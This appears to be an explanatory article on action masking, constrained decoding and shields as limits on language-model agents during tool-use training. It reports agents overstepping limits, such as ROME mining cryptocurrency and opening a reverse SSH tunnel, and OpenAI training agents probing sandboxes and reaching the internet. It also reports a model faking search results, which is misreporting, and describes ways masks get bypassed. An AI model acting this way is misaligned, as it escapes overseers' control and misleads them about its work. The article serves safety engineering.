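# Action masking and constrained decoding as limits on what language models try while learning to use tools

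## What are tool calls, policies and action masks?

Action masking comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and collecting rewards. At every step, a rule called the mask gives forbidden actions zero probability, so the program cannot choose them. Developers of game-playing agents adopted masks because most moves in a complicated game are illegal at any given moment. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the example of the video game Dota 2, where an agent has 1,837,080 actions in total and can buy an item only when the player has enough gold. Constrained decoding is the counterpart for language models. As a model produces text piece by piece, this method gives zero probability to every piece that would break a prescribed format.

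Both techniques are used in training AI agents, which are language models that operate software. These models learn by attempting tasks with working programs, and some attempts can delete data, leak credentials or attack other machines. A mask can prevent certain attempts, but it also interferes with learning, because the training algorithm computes its updates from the probabilities that the mask alters.

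### How a language model calls a tool

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A sampler draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and the model computes again. Text is all that comes out. To let the model act, developers list a set of tools in its prompt, each with a name and its arguments, and train the model to write requests in a fixed format. The usual choice is JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. A request to delete a file might read:

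```
{"name": "delete_file", "arguments": {"path": "/home/ana/build/old.log"}}
```

Writing this line does not change the file. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, detects the request, parses the JSON, finds the function `delete_file`, runs it with the given path and adds the result to the model's text. The model then continues writing. A tool call is this whole exchange, from the text of the request to its execution.

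Some tokens in a tool call matter much more than others. The format determines the braces, quotation marks and the keys `name` and `arguments`. The few tokens after `"name":` determine which tool is called, and the tokens of the path determine its target. A small change to the path can make a routine cleanup harmful.

Agents repeat the cycle many times within one task. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by ROME's developers, describes how this agent model works through a command-line framework. At each step, ROME chooses to reply directly, call a tool or call a specialised sub-agent, and it gets the results back as observations.

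### Policies, logits and masks

The policy is the probability distribution over next actions that the model computes from the current state. For a language model the state is the text so far and an action is the next token. The network first gives each token a logit, an unnormalised score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(l_a)}{\sum_b \exp(l_b)}$$

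Here $l_a$ is the logit of action $a$ in state $s$. Huang and Ontañón give an example with four actions whose logits are all 1.0, so each action has a probability of 0.25. If the third action is illegal, the mask replaces its logit with a huge negative number (they use −100,000,000), and the softmax then gives 0.33 to each of the other three and almost nothing to the third.

The full policy is the distribution before masking, and the masked policy is the distribution after it. The allowed mass, written Z, is the total probability of the allowed actions under the full policy, here 0.75. Masking divides the probability of each allowed action by Z, so 0.25 becomes 0.33.

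With a language model, software recomputes the mask before each token from the tool's schema, a formal description of the fields and values a call may contain. The mask often leaves only one candidate, called a forced token. For example, if the format fixes the order of the keys, only `name` can follow the opening brace and quotation mark of the call above. A forced token has a masked probability of 1, whatever probability the full policy gave it.

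### How training changes the policy

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. It consists of the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and its final answer. A scoring procedure then gives the rollout a reward, a number that measures success. The company DeepSeek, for example, explains in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that it scores reasoning and agent tasks by applying rules to the outcome, and general tasks with a reward model that follows a rubric for each prompt.

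Training then changes the model's parameters, θ, so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more probable. The basic tool for this is the policy gradient, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives as

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

The first factor inside the brackets is the direction to move the parameters to make the sampled action $a_t$ more probable. The second, $\hat{A}_t$, is the advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse the action did than a baseline. Each sampled step pushes its action's probability up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative, and the update averages these pushes over all sampled steps.

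Updating the probability of one action also changes the others, because the probabilities have to sum to one. If the sampler draws the first action in the unmasked toy case and the reward is +1, the gradient on the four logits is 0.75 for the first and −0.25 for each of the other three, even though they weren't sampled. The difficulty with masks starts with whether updates should still change a forbidden action in this way when the sampler could never have drawn it.

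Producing rollouts is expensive, so trainers usually take several update steps on the same batch. After the first step the current policy is no longer the policy that generated the data. The importance ratio corrects for the difference by dividing the probability of a sampled token under the current policy by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

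A token that the sampler drew at probability 0.10 and that now has probability 0.13 has a ratio of 1.3. Large ratios make training unstable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), therefore clips them:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

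With ε = 0.2, the objective for a token with a positive advantage stops growing once the ratio passes 1.2, so our token at 1.3 gets no further upward push from this batch. For a token with a negative advantage, the downward push stops once the ratio falls below 0.8. Because of the minimum, clipping applies only where a further change would improve the objective. If an update has made a token with a negative advantage more likely, the full downward push remains.

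Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek uses, keeps this clipped term and takes its baseline from a group of rollouts on the same prompt:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

If two of eight rollouts succeed with reward 1 and six fail with reward 0, the mean is 0.25, so the successes have an advantage of 0.75 and the failures −0.25. GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response and can subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The right side of the equation doesn't depend on $t$, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a long rollout includes one reckless command but still passes its tests, training reinforces that command along with everything else.

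Clipping does not protect against this. It limits the incentive for large updates, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions that it does not bound the ratio itself or guarantee safety. It also acts after the rollouts are over, when any harm from a tool call has already happened.

### Why exploration is a hazard

Reinforcement learning needs the model to try varied actions, because an update can only compare actions that appear in the rollouts. Early in training, the model doesn't yet know which actions to avoid, so it learns about some bad ones by taking them. A wrong answer does no harm when a model only answers questions, but a model with a shell, a command line through which it can run any program, can do damage with a bad command. Training also involves many samples. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 distinct environments and 85,000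 prompts for the agent training of DeepSeek-V3.2, and each prompt yields a group of rollouts.

Developers contain the risk with sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that are supposed to cut the agent off from anything that matters. *Let It Flow* reports that the sandbox for ROME failed to contain it. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred intermittently over several runs, and their timestamps matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. According to the model's logs, it had started those calls itself. Without any task prompt asking it to, the agent had diverted graphics processors to mining and, in one instance, opened a reverse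 SSH tunnel to an external address. Such a tunnel is an outbound connection through which an outside machine can reach back in.

*Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning but describes it in the part on assembling training data. That part opens with the generation of example rollouts, for which the developers ran several agent frameworks with different language models. It is therefore unclear whether ROME acted during its own training or another model acted while producing data for it. The developers do not say how many episodes were involved. Reuters reporters, in AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), examined more than 200 documents and found no evidence that agents running on Chinese models had independently escaped to the wider internet. That finding is hard to reconcile with ROME's tunnel unless an outbound connection does not count as an escape.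 The incident does support the narrower claim that a model sampling tool calls during development took harmful actions no one had requested, and that the developers learned of them from a firewall.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives better evidence that training can strengthen such behaviour. In training runs that began in May and June 2026, agents without permission to use the internet found ways onto it. When OpenAI later reviewed one run, it found that agents had probed their surroundings for hidden files and weak points at a rising rate, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. (The break-in at the software platform Hugging Face, which made the case famous, happened in July, during tests.) According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the probing grew in situations where the tools that the agents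 were supposed to use were missing or broken, and some of the rollouts that relied on it earned positive rewards. Because all the tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, a reward for finishing the task also reinforces the probing that led to it.

### Blocking, penalising and masking

A developer can block an agent's action after the model has written the tool call. A shield is a component that stops an agent from executing actions classified as unsafe, in training or in use. ROME's command-line framework includes a simple shield, a set of hooks that check each tool call before and after it runs and can intercept destructive commands. The shield prevents the harm if it recognises the call, but the call remains in the rollout. If the rollout goes on to succeed, the update makes the blocked call more probable.

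Another approach is to let the model make an invalid call and subtract a penalty from its reward. Huang and Ontañón compared penalties with masks in a simplified strategy game in which an agent trained with PPO had to harvest resources. The agent lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid move. On the smallest map, a 4×4 grid, agents with a penalty of 0.01 reached an average return of 40. With a penalty of 1, they learned to make no invalid moves but also harvested nothing. On the three larger maps, agents trained with penalties never averaged a return above 1, while agents with a mask reached 40 on every map. Unmasked agents struggle on larger maps because they rarely find a first reward by chance. A random choice picks a valid unit 12.5 per cent of the time on the smallest map and 0.34 per cent of the time on the largest.

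This result transfers only partly to language models. Huang and Ontañón's agents started from nothing, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning with most of its probability already on sensible calls, so it will find rewards without a mask far more easily. But an invalid move in their game only wasted a turn. When a call can delete a database, a penalty has a larger defect, because it comes only after the database is gone. After their incident, ROME's developers chose a related remedy. They planted security traps in otherwise ordinary tasks, produced example solutions that avoided them, and used these in the later stages of training. This teaches caution in advance, but it only makes dangerous calls less likely, and a model that samples enough calls will sometimes make one.

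A mask acts earliest, while the model is still generating the call. If `delete_file` is off limits, the tokens that would complete the name have zero probability, so there is nothing to intercept or penalise. But a mask can block only the hazards it can recognise from the tokens themselves. ROME's tunnel and its mining both went through tool calls that executed code, so a mask that restricts only tool names could have stopped them only by blocking all code execution.

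A call that the mask forbids never appears in a rollout, so no reward ever bears on it, but the full policy, without the mask, still gives it a probability. Huang and Ontañón prove that a gradient computed from the masked policy is a valid policy gradient. A trainer can also sample under the mask and compute the update from the full policy, which pushes the parameters in a different direction. The central question is therefore whether the tokens that a mask removes or forces should receive policy-gradient updates. The answer determines what the model learns about forbidden calls and what it is likely to do if the mask is later removed.

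## How does constrained decoding turn a tool schema into a token mask?

The way software compiles a tool's schema determines which tokens the mask removes and which it forces. The software translates the schema into a grammar, then uses the grammar to build an automaton that tracks the position in the output. At each step, it uses the automaton to find the tokens allowed at that position and sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity.

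### From schema to grammar

Take a small tool, `clean_folder`, which deletes files from one of two folders if their names match a pattern. A developer describes its arguments in JSON Schema, the standard notation for such schemas:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "folder": {"type": "string", "enum": ["build", "cache"]},
    "pattern": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["folder", "pattern"],
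  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `enum` entry lists the only two values `folder` may take, while `pattern` may be any string. The last two lines make both fields required and allow no others.

A schema describes finished objects. To choose the next token, the software also needs to know which characters may follow an unfinished one, and for that it uses a grammar, a set of rules that spell out each symbol as a sequence of characters and other symbols:

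```
call   ::= '{"folder": ' folder ', "pattern": ' string '}'
folder ::= '"build"' | '"cache"'
string ::= '"' [^"\]* '"'
```

The vertical bar means "or", and `[^"\]*` stands for any run of characters other than quotation marks and backslashes. For brevity, this grammar omits escaped characters and allows only one way of spacing the output.

It also fixes the order of the keys. XGrammar, an open-source engine for constrained decoding, does the same by default. According to XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage*, developers can allow the keys in any order, but the grammar then stops tracking which keys have appeared. For our tool, that grammar would accept a call that includes `folder` twice and leaves out `pattern`.

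### From grammar to mask

An automaton is a set of states connected by transitions, each labelled with a character. The automaton for `clean_folder` has a state for each position in the fixed text, a fork where the folder's name begins and a loop inside the pattern. The engine starts in the first state and follows the transitions for the characters the model has written. The state it reaches determines which characters may come next.

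Most tokens contain several characters, so the engine tests a token by following its characters in order from the current state. If every character has a transition, the engine allows the token, even if it ends in the middle of a word or continues into the next part of the call.

Suppose a model's vocabulary had only 14 tokens: `{"`, `}`, `"}`, `": "`, `", "`, `folder`, `pattern`, `build`, `cache`, `home`, `*`, `.log`, `<` and a marker that ends the text. A call that deletes the log files in `build` would then take eleven steps:

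| Step | End of the text so far | Allowed tokens | Sampled token | Forced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | `{"` | `{"` | yes |
| 2 | `{"` | `folder` | `folder` | yes |
| 3 | `{"folder` | `": "` | `": "` | yes |
| 4 | `"folder": "` | `build`, `cache` | `build` | no |
| 5 | `"build` | `", "` | `", "` | yes |
| 6 | `"build", "` | `pattern` | `pattern` | yes |
| 7 | `"pattern` | `": "` | `": "` | yes |
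| 8 | `"pattern": "` | 11 of the 14 | `*` | no |
| 9 | `"*` | the same 11 | `.log` | no |
| 10 | `"*.log` | the same 11 | `"}` | no |
| 11 | `"*.log"}` | end marker | end marker | yes |

At every step the engine sets the logits of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability exactly zero. At step 4 the model cannot write `home`, however high its probability under the full policy.

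Seven of the eleven tokens are forced, so the model chooses only the folder and the pattern. Inside the pattern, the mask removes only three tokens: the end marker, `": "` and `", "`. The last two would close the string with their quotation mark and then add a colon or comma, which isn't allowed there. The string rule allows almost everything else, which limits the hazards a schema can exclude.

A finite automaton is enough for this tool but not for data that can nest to any depth. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a user interface whose elements can contain further elements. To close every bracket, the engine has to track how many are still open. A pushdown automaton does this with a stack, adding an entry when it enters a rule and removing the entry when it finishes the rule. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) builds its automaton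 over bytes because some tokens contain only part of a character.

### Why grammar symbols and tokens do not line up

A single model token can span several grammar symbols. The token `": "`, for example, contains a closing quotation mark, a colon, a space and an opening quotation mark. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) calls such tokens bridge tokens. A simpler engine could reject them and allow only tokens that fit within one symbol, such as a brace, a quotation mark or a stretch of white space. It would still produce valid JSON, but it would push the model into spellings that the model would rarely choose.

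Excluding bridge tokens can make the answers worse. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on 400 math word problems and asked for the reasoning and the answer in JSON. The model solved 41.5 per cent without a constraint, 30.8 per cent when the engine excluded bridge tokens, and 41.8 per cent with DOMINO, the researchers' own engine.

DOMINO does most of its computation before generation starts. For each state of a scanner, which recognises the grammar's basic symbols, it records which symbols every token in the vocabulary would continue, complete or begin. It arranges these sequences in a tree. During generation, a parser follows the tree and discards the branches that the grammar forbids at that point. A setting called lookahead limits how many symbol boundaries a token may cross. The 30.8 per cent came from a lookahead of zero. A lookahead of one gave only 10 per cent, and only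 an unlimited lookahead restored the model's accuracy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a method minimally invasive if it allows every valid output that the unconstrained model could produce.

Strictly forced tokens are also rarer than the toy example suggests, because the model can often split the same text into tokens in several ways. A real vocabulary usually contains `f` and `fo` as well as `folder`, and all three are legal after `{"`. Similarly, OpenAI lists a brace alone, a brace with a quotation mark and a brace with a line break among the valid first tokens of a simple object. If the model strongly prefers one of the legal tokens, that token's masked probability is close to 1 but not exactly 1, so a training update can still change it.

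Some systems skip the model wherever the text is fixed. Guidance, a library for writing templates, can insert the braces and keys directly, which saves computation. But a separate program must split the inserted text into tokens, and its split may differ from the one the model would usually produce. On the same word problems, Mistral 7B scored 34.5 per cent with a Guidance template. A version with flexible spacing reached 40.3 per cent but generated text at about half the unconstrained speed. The sampler also never computes probabilities for the tokens it inserts, which matters for training.

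### Keeping the cost low

Meta's Llama 3.1 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and testing each token at every step is slow. Dong and colleagues measured 65.8 milliseconds per mask for a basic pushdown automaton with a general JSON grammar, roughly ten times as long as a fast server takes to generate a token with the 8-billion-parameter model.

XGrammar avoids most of these tests because the current position within a rule is usually enough to tell whether a token is legal. Inside the pattern of `clean_folder`, for example, `home` is legal whatever surrounds the string. But the token `"}` closes the string and adds a brace, and whether a brace may follow depends on the enclosing rule. For Llama 3.1 and the JSON grammar, only 1,134 tokens require checking the enclosing rule. XGrammar checks the rest in advance and stores the results for each position. At most positions a grammar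 allows either nearly all tokens or nearly none, so the engine stores only the exceptions, which cuts memory use from 160 megabytes to 0.46.

The engine also works out in advance what can follow each rule. Only a closing brace can follow the pattern in our example, so the engine can reject `", "` and `": "` before generation starts. This step reduces the 1,134 difficult tokens to 120. With all its optimisations, XGrammar needs 0.018 milliseconds per mask, and it computes the mask on the main processor while the graphics processor computes the logits. Switching XGrammar on raised the time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds for a single request. With a slowdown this small, a developer could leave a mask on for an entire training run.

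Advance preparation helps less when every request comes with a different set of tools. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, drew random sets from a pool of 1,908 tools and found that no two requests shared a complete grammar. But with 100 tools per request, 79.9 per cent of the grammars' parts had already appeared. XGrammar-2 therefore stores the parts separately and prepares most new ones only when generation reaches them. On realistic tool-calling conversations, it prepared a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, while its predecessor took more than 1,000.

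### Free reasoning and a list of permitted tools

If a grammar applied from the first token, an agent could not reason before acting. Structural tags solve this by applying the grammar only during tool calls. The developer registers a trigger, usually the first characters of the tag that opens a tool call. The model can write any text until the trigger appears. The engine then applies the chosen tool's grammar until the closing tag, after which the model can write freely again. One recipe in *Structural Tag Usage* requires a block of reasoning first and then allows ordinary text with tool calls in it.

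The same mechanism restricts tool names. The developer registers one tag for each permitted tool, with the tool's name in the opening tag and its schema as the content. After the trigger, the mask allows only tokens that continue one of the registered names. If the list contains `read_file` and `clean_folder`, the model can't write `delete_file` there. Once the model has written a name, the engine applies that tool's schema to the arguments. XGrammar-2 detects the registered tags with an Aho–Corasick automaton, a standard way to find many strings in a single pass. A request can also narrow the list for a single turn with the allowed-tools setting in XGrammar's *OpenAI Tool Call Schema*.

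The list works only if the trigger covers every format that the harness accepts as a call. One parser in vLLM, a popular open-source server for language models, recognises calls in plain JSON lists, code blocks and several kinds of tags, according to vLLM's *Tool Calling*. If the trigger covered only one of these formats, the model could bypass the list by writing a call in another.

Developers can also block all tool calls. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running engines such as vLLM, can do this by banning the strings that open a call. NVIDIA warns in *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)* that if the prompt still describes the tools, answers may contain awkward phrasing or fragments that look like calls.

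### Strict schemas from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI introduced strict schemas to its API in August 2024. On its test of complex schemas, the older gpt-4-0613 matched the schema less than 40 per cent of the time. With training alone, the newer gpt-4o-2024-08-06 matched it 93 per cent of the time. Adding a token mask raised this to 100 per cent, because the mask enforces the format, whereas training only makes it more likely.

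OpenAI also listed exceptions. The output could break the schema if the model refused an unsafe request or reached its length limit, and the values inside valid JSON could still be wrong. The last exception is visible in tests on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard by the XGrammar-2 developers. With the constraint, every call that the models produced had valid arguments, but many calls were still wrong:

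| Model | Correct calls without constraint | Correct calls with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 6.1% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 33.1% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 59.5% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 45.6% | 86.4% |

Strict schemas are now a standard option. When developers set `strict: true` on a tool, OpenAI guarantees that the model's arguments will match the schema, for a supported subset of JSON Schema. OpenAI's *Function calling* also describes custom tools, which take free-form text that no JSON schema restricts. Anthropic uses the same setting and calls the method grammar-constrained sampling in *Strict tool use*. Anthropic's version began as a public beta for two Claude models and guaranteed tool names as well as arguments, according to an earlier edition of its *Structured outputs*.

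Open-source servers vary more. vLLM always applies the mask when a request names a tool or requires a call. When the model may choose whether to call a tool, vLLM constrains the arguments only if at least one tool sets `strict: true`. According to an earlier edition of vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the server applied no constraint in this case. Even with the mask, vLLM's developers promise a "validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

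NVIDIA turns structural tags on by default in Dynamo, whether or not the model must call a tool. But if Dynamo can't build a tag for a particular parser or schema, it may run the request without a constraint instead of rejecting it. This is convenient for a chat service but risky for developers who rely on the mask to prevent harmful calls during training, so they need to check that the mask was active.

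### When a schema stops the model from calling tools

A mask can also remove calls that the developer wants. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, investigated a production agent that stopped using its tools when its answer had to follow a JSON schema. They tested six open-weight models, with 20 to 397 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on business research tasks that needed outside information. Each model ran five rounds with tools only, five with tools and an answer schema, and five with the schema only.

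With only tools, every model called a tool in every round. When the schema was added, the open-weight models never called a tool, while GPT-5.4-mini still did in every round. Simpler schemas didn't help, nor did an instruction to use tools or a setting that required a tool call. With only the schema, all the models wrote valid JSON in every round, except one that did so in 80 per cent of rounds when it ran on vLLM.

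Li, Zhang and Lv traced the cause in SGLang, another open-source server. SGLang passed the answer schema to XGrammar, which built a mask for the whole response. Qwen models open a tool call with a tag that starts with `<`, but a JSON object must start with a brace. The mask therefore gave the tool-call tag zero probability at the only point where a call could begin.

A JSON string may contain `<`, as step 8 of the `clean_folder` example shows, so their further claim that JSON forbids the character at every position is wrong. They inspected only three positions. But a `<` inside a string is part of the answer, so the model still can't start a tool call there.

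Li, Zhang and Lv also hypothesize that models may give the schema priority over acting, but the mask alone explains the missing calls. The failure also appeared on vLLM, but this is weak evidence for a cause inside the models because vLLM uses grammar masks too. Five rounds per condition is a small sample, but a token with zero probability is never sampled. The tracing covers only SGLang and the Qwen format, so the cause is less certain for the other open-weight models.

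The failure is easy to miss because the output still matches the schema. GPT-OSS-20B tended to return empty lists. Qwen3.5-122B filled a field with the words "Simulated Web Search Results" without having searched. Some outputs contained a field stating that a search was needed.

Li, Zhang and Lv also tried several fine-tuned versions, including one trained with GRPO on 200 samples, and none of them called a tool under the combined constraint. Training changes the logits, but the mask then overrides them. Reinforcement-learning rollouts collected with this configuration would contain no tool calls to learn from.

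The remedy is to apply the schema later. Li, Zhang and Lv let the model call tools without a constraint, then ran it again with the results in its prompt and the schema switched on. Tool use returned to 100 per cent, with five to eight calls per session, and the answers still matched the schema, but this required an extra run of the model. Anthropic offers tool use and schema-constrained answers in a single request, according to the current edition of its *Structured outputs*. NVIDIA's Dynamo has an option, off by default, that lets the model choose between a tool call and an answer that follows the schema.

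## Which dangerous tool calls can a mask prevent?

A mask compiled from a schema prevents a harmful tool call only if the schema rules out the form of that call. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, who train controllers for robots, vehicles and power systems, have worked out when restricting an agent's actions guarantees safety. Their theory of shields also applies to token masks, but harmful tool calls are harder to identify in advance than harmful machine movements.

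### Choosing from a safe list or correcting the choice

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues explain shields with a water tank example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While its inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second always flows out. Frequent switching wears out the valve, so it must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. An agent learns by trial and error when to open the valve so that heating uses as little energy as possible.

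To build the shield, developers write the safety rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold always, eventually or in the next step. They add a rough description of how the tank can behave. An algorithm then treats the agent and the tank as opponents in a game and finds every situation from which the agent can avoid a violation, whatever the tank does. The shield forbids any action that could lead out of these situations. It therefore stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, even if the tank is not yet full, because three seconds of full inflow would add 6 litres before the agent could close it again.

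A preemptive shield works as an action mask, giving the agent a list of safe actions before each choice. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. When this happens during training, Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the agent for its choice or giving it the reward that the substitute earned. If the agent collects the substitute's reward, unsafe choices can become part of its best strategy, since the shield always makes them harmless. Punishment discourages unsafe choices but doesn't guarantee that they disappear. The shield therefore has to stay on after training under either scoring method.

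A post-posed shield can protect an agent whose training is already over, but the agent may have learned a strategy that the shield keeps interrupting. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared agents trained under a shield with agents that received one only after training, on control problems such as cruise control. The agents trained under the shield did better because they had learned a nearly optimal strategy within its limits.

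### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways to keep an agent within a safe set. Masking lets the agent choose only safe actions. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or a backup controller's output. Projection finds the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. The researchers tested all three on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each.

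All three methods kept the agents safe throughout training, while unshielded agents still broke the safety rules after their performance had levelled off. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least often. Adding a fixed penalty for each unsafe choice improved both replacement and projection enough to beat the average of the unshielded agents.

This ranking probably doesn't carry over to language models. The drone's actions vary continuously, and the researchers' mask for such actions restricted them to a box that left out many safe ones. Krasowski and colleagues consider masking particularly easy to build for discrete choices, such as tokens, and report that it performs well there. Projection suits tool calls poorly because it needs a distance between actions, and `read_file` and `delete_file` have no obvious distance between them. Replacement has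 a counterpart in tool use, since a harness that refuses a call and returns an error message has in effect replaced the call with doing nothing.

### What a guarantee requires

Krasowski and colleagues define a safety function φ that gives 1 if it can verify an action as safe in the current state and 0 otherwise:

$$\varphi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is verified safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

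The function may reject safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. Every state that an accepted action can lead to must also be safe and have at least one accepted action. An agent that starts in such a state and takes only accepted actions will stay safe to the end of the task.

For a token mask, this guarantee holds only if the rule forbids every unsafe call, the sampler applies the mask at every step, and the agent has no other way to act. The first condition is the hardest to meet because it requires a correct model of the environment. According to Krasowski and colleagues, that model must cover everything relevant to safety, including uncertainty, and the agent must observe the state within known limits of error. Alshiekh and colleagues place the same kind of condition on their guarantee. Their shield for the water tank would permit an overflow if the real valve let in 3 litres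 per second, more than its model assumes.

The other conditions depend on the software around the model. If a server can't build a grammar and falls back to unconstrained generation, as NVIDIA's Dynamo may do, the guarantee fails even if the rule is correct. Restricting a file tool to a list of paths also guarantees little if the agent has a shell, which can delete files too. A developer therefore has to consider all the agent's tools together.

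Finally, the mask must leave a safe option open, which for an agent with tools is often to call none of them. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) observes that when a grammar over tool names restricts the possible answers, it is most likely to exclude the answer that names no tool. A grammar that excludes this answer would force the agent to call a tool even when the only safe choice is to decline.

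### One hazard, three tools

Suppose Ana wants an agent to clean up old log files in her `build` folder. She could give it a `delete_file` tool whose argument comes from a fixed list:

```
"path": {"enum": ["/home/ana/build/old.log", "/home/ana/build/test.log"]}
```

The mask allows only two calls, and Ana can inspect both before training starts. It always blocks every other path, which is the strongest protection a token mask offers.

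The list becomes impractical if the names of the log files change every day. Ana could replace it with a pattern, provided that her engine supports patterns:

```
"path": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^/home/ana/build/[a-z]+\\.log$"}
```

The expression `[a-z]+` stands for one or more lower-case letters. The mask can still check at every token whether the path fits, so the agent can't name a file in another folder or one with a different ending. But there are now too many possible paths to inspect, so Ana has to trust that every path that fits the pattern is safe to delete. The mask would allow the agent to delete `crash.log` even if it contained the only record of a failed test.

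With a shell tool, the schema says almost nothing:

```
"command": {"type": "string"}
```

Ana's mask removes only tokens that would break the JSON string. Any shell command can be written as a valid string, so the mask can ensure that the agent calls the shell in the right format, but it doesn't limit what the command does.

The three tools differ in how much you can tell about a call's effect from its text. A grammar accepts or rejects a call based only on its characters, but the call's effect also depends on the state of the machine. Deleting `old.log` is harmless once the program that writes to it has finished, but may destroy results while that program is still running. A fixed grammar must either allow the deletion in both cases or block it in both, because the string is the same.

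*Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' tool calls in an operating system's kernel. One of its examples is a short shell command that puts a dot in front of every file name in the current folder, which hides the files on Unix systems. The example runs it in `/var/www`, where web servers commonly keep their pages, so it could take a website offline. In a folder of drafts, the same command would be a nuisance. The system combines hand-written rules with a layer that uses a language model to judge a call's intent. Without that layer, it caught only 10 of 37 dangerous prompts. Those rules examined finished calls, and a token mask has even less information because it acts while the model is still writing the call.

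Rice's theorem in computability theory implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it would have a particular effect. A rule can still be safe if it blocks whatever can't be verified. For example, Ana could restrict the shell to a short list of complete commands. The shell would then be as predictable as the tool with two paths, but it would lose most of its usefulness to the agent.

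### When the safe set changes with the state

A mask can take the state of the environment into account if software recomputes it from that state. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, do this for simulated household robots. Their agent first explores a home and records where the relevant objects are. It then plans with a formal model that lists the preconditions and effects of every action. If *s* is the current state, *u* the part of an action that the language model has already written, and L(*s*) the set of texts that spell out the actions possible in *s*, the allowed next tokens are

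$$C(s,u) = \{v \mid u \cdot v \in \text{Prefix}(L(s))\}$$

A token *v* is legal if adding it to the text so far still gives the beginning of a possible action. After each complete action, the software updates the state and recomputes which actions are possible, so it can permit an action at one point and forbid the same text at another.

With open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, the agent completed between 90.3 and 99.5 per cent of tasks on two benchmarks, VirtualHome and ALFWorld. The smallest model beat a 27-billion-parameter model that acted directly on images by 32.0 percentage points on VirtualHome and 63.4 on ALFWorld. The mask was only part of the reason. On ALFWorld, the mask and a search over possible plans each solved less than a third of the tasks when used alone, but more than 95 per cent when combined. The mask excludes actions that can't be carried out, but a plan of feasible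 actions may still fail to reach the goal.

The guarantee that every plan is feasible depends on the formal model and on the robot's perception of the room. Most of the remaining failures came from perception, as expected from the conditions for a shield. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) applies a related idea to general-purpose robot models. It enforces requirements written in temporal logic, such as a task order or a time limit, while changing the model's distribution over actions as little as possible.

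Ana's harness could also query the operating system for the logs in use and compile a new list of paths before each call. This would add little delay, because engines such as XGrammar-2 prepare new grammars quickly. But a log's status can change after the engine builds the mask and before the tool runs, so the harness would have to lock the files or check them again just before deleting anything.

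The commercial agent Manus already uses a mask of this kind, though for reliability rather than safety. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes how Manus masks tool names according to the stage of a conversation. For example, when a user sends new input, the agent has to reply before it can use a tool. All browser tools have names that begin with `browser_` and all command-line tools have names that begin with `shell_`, so the software can permit or exclude a whole group through its first tokens. The prompt still describes every tool, because removing descriptions would force the server to process the prompt again, and with Claude Sonnet uncached input cost ten times as much as cached input.

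### From written policies to decoding constraints

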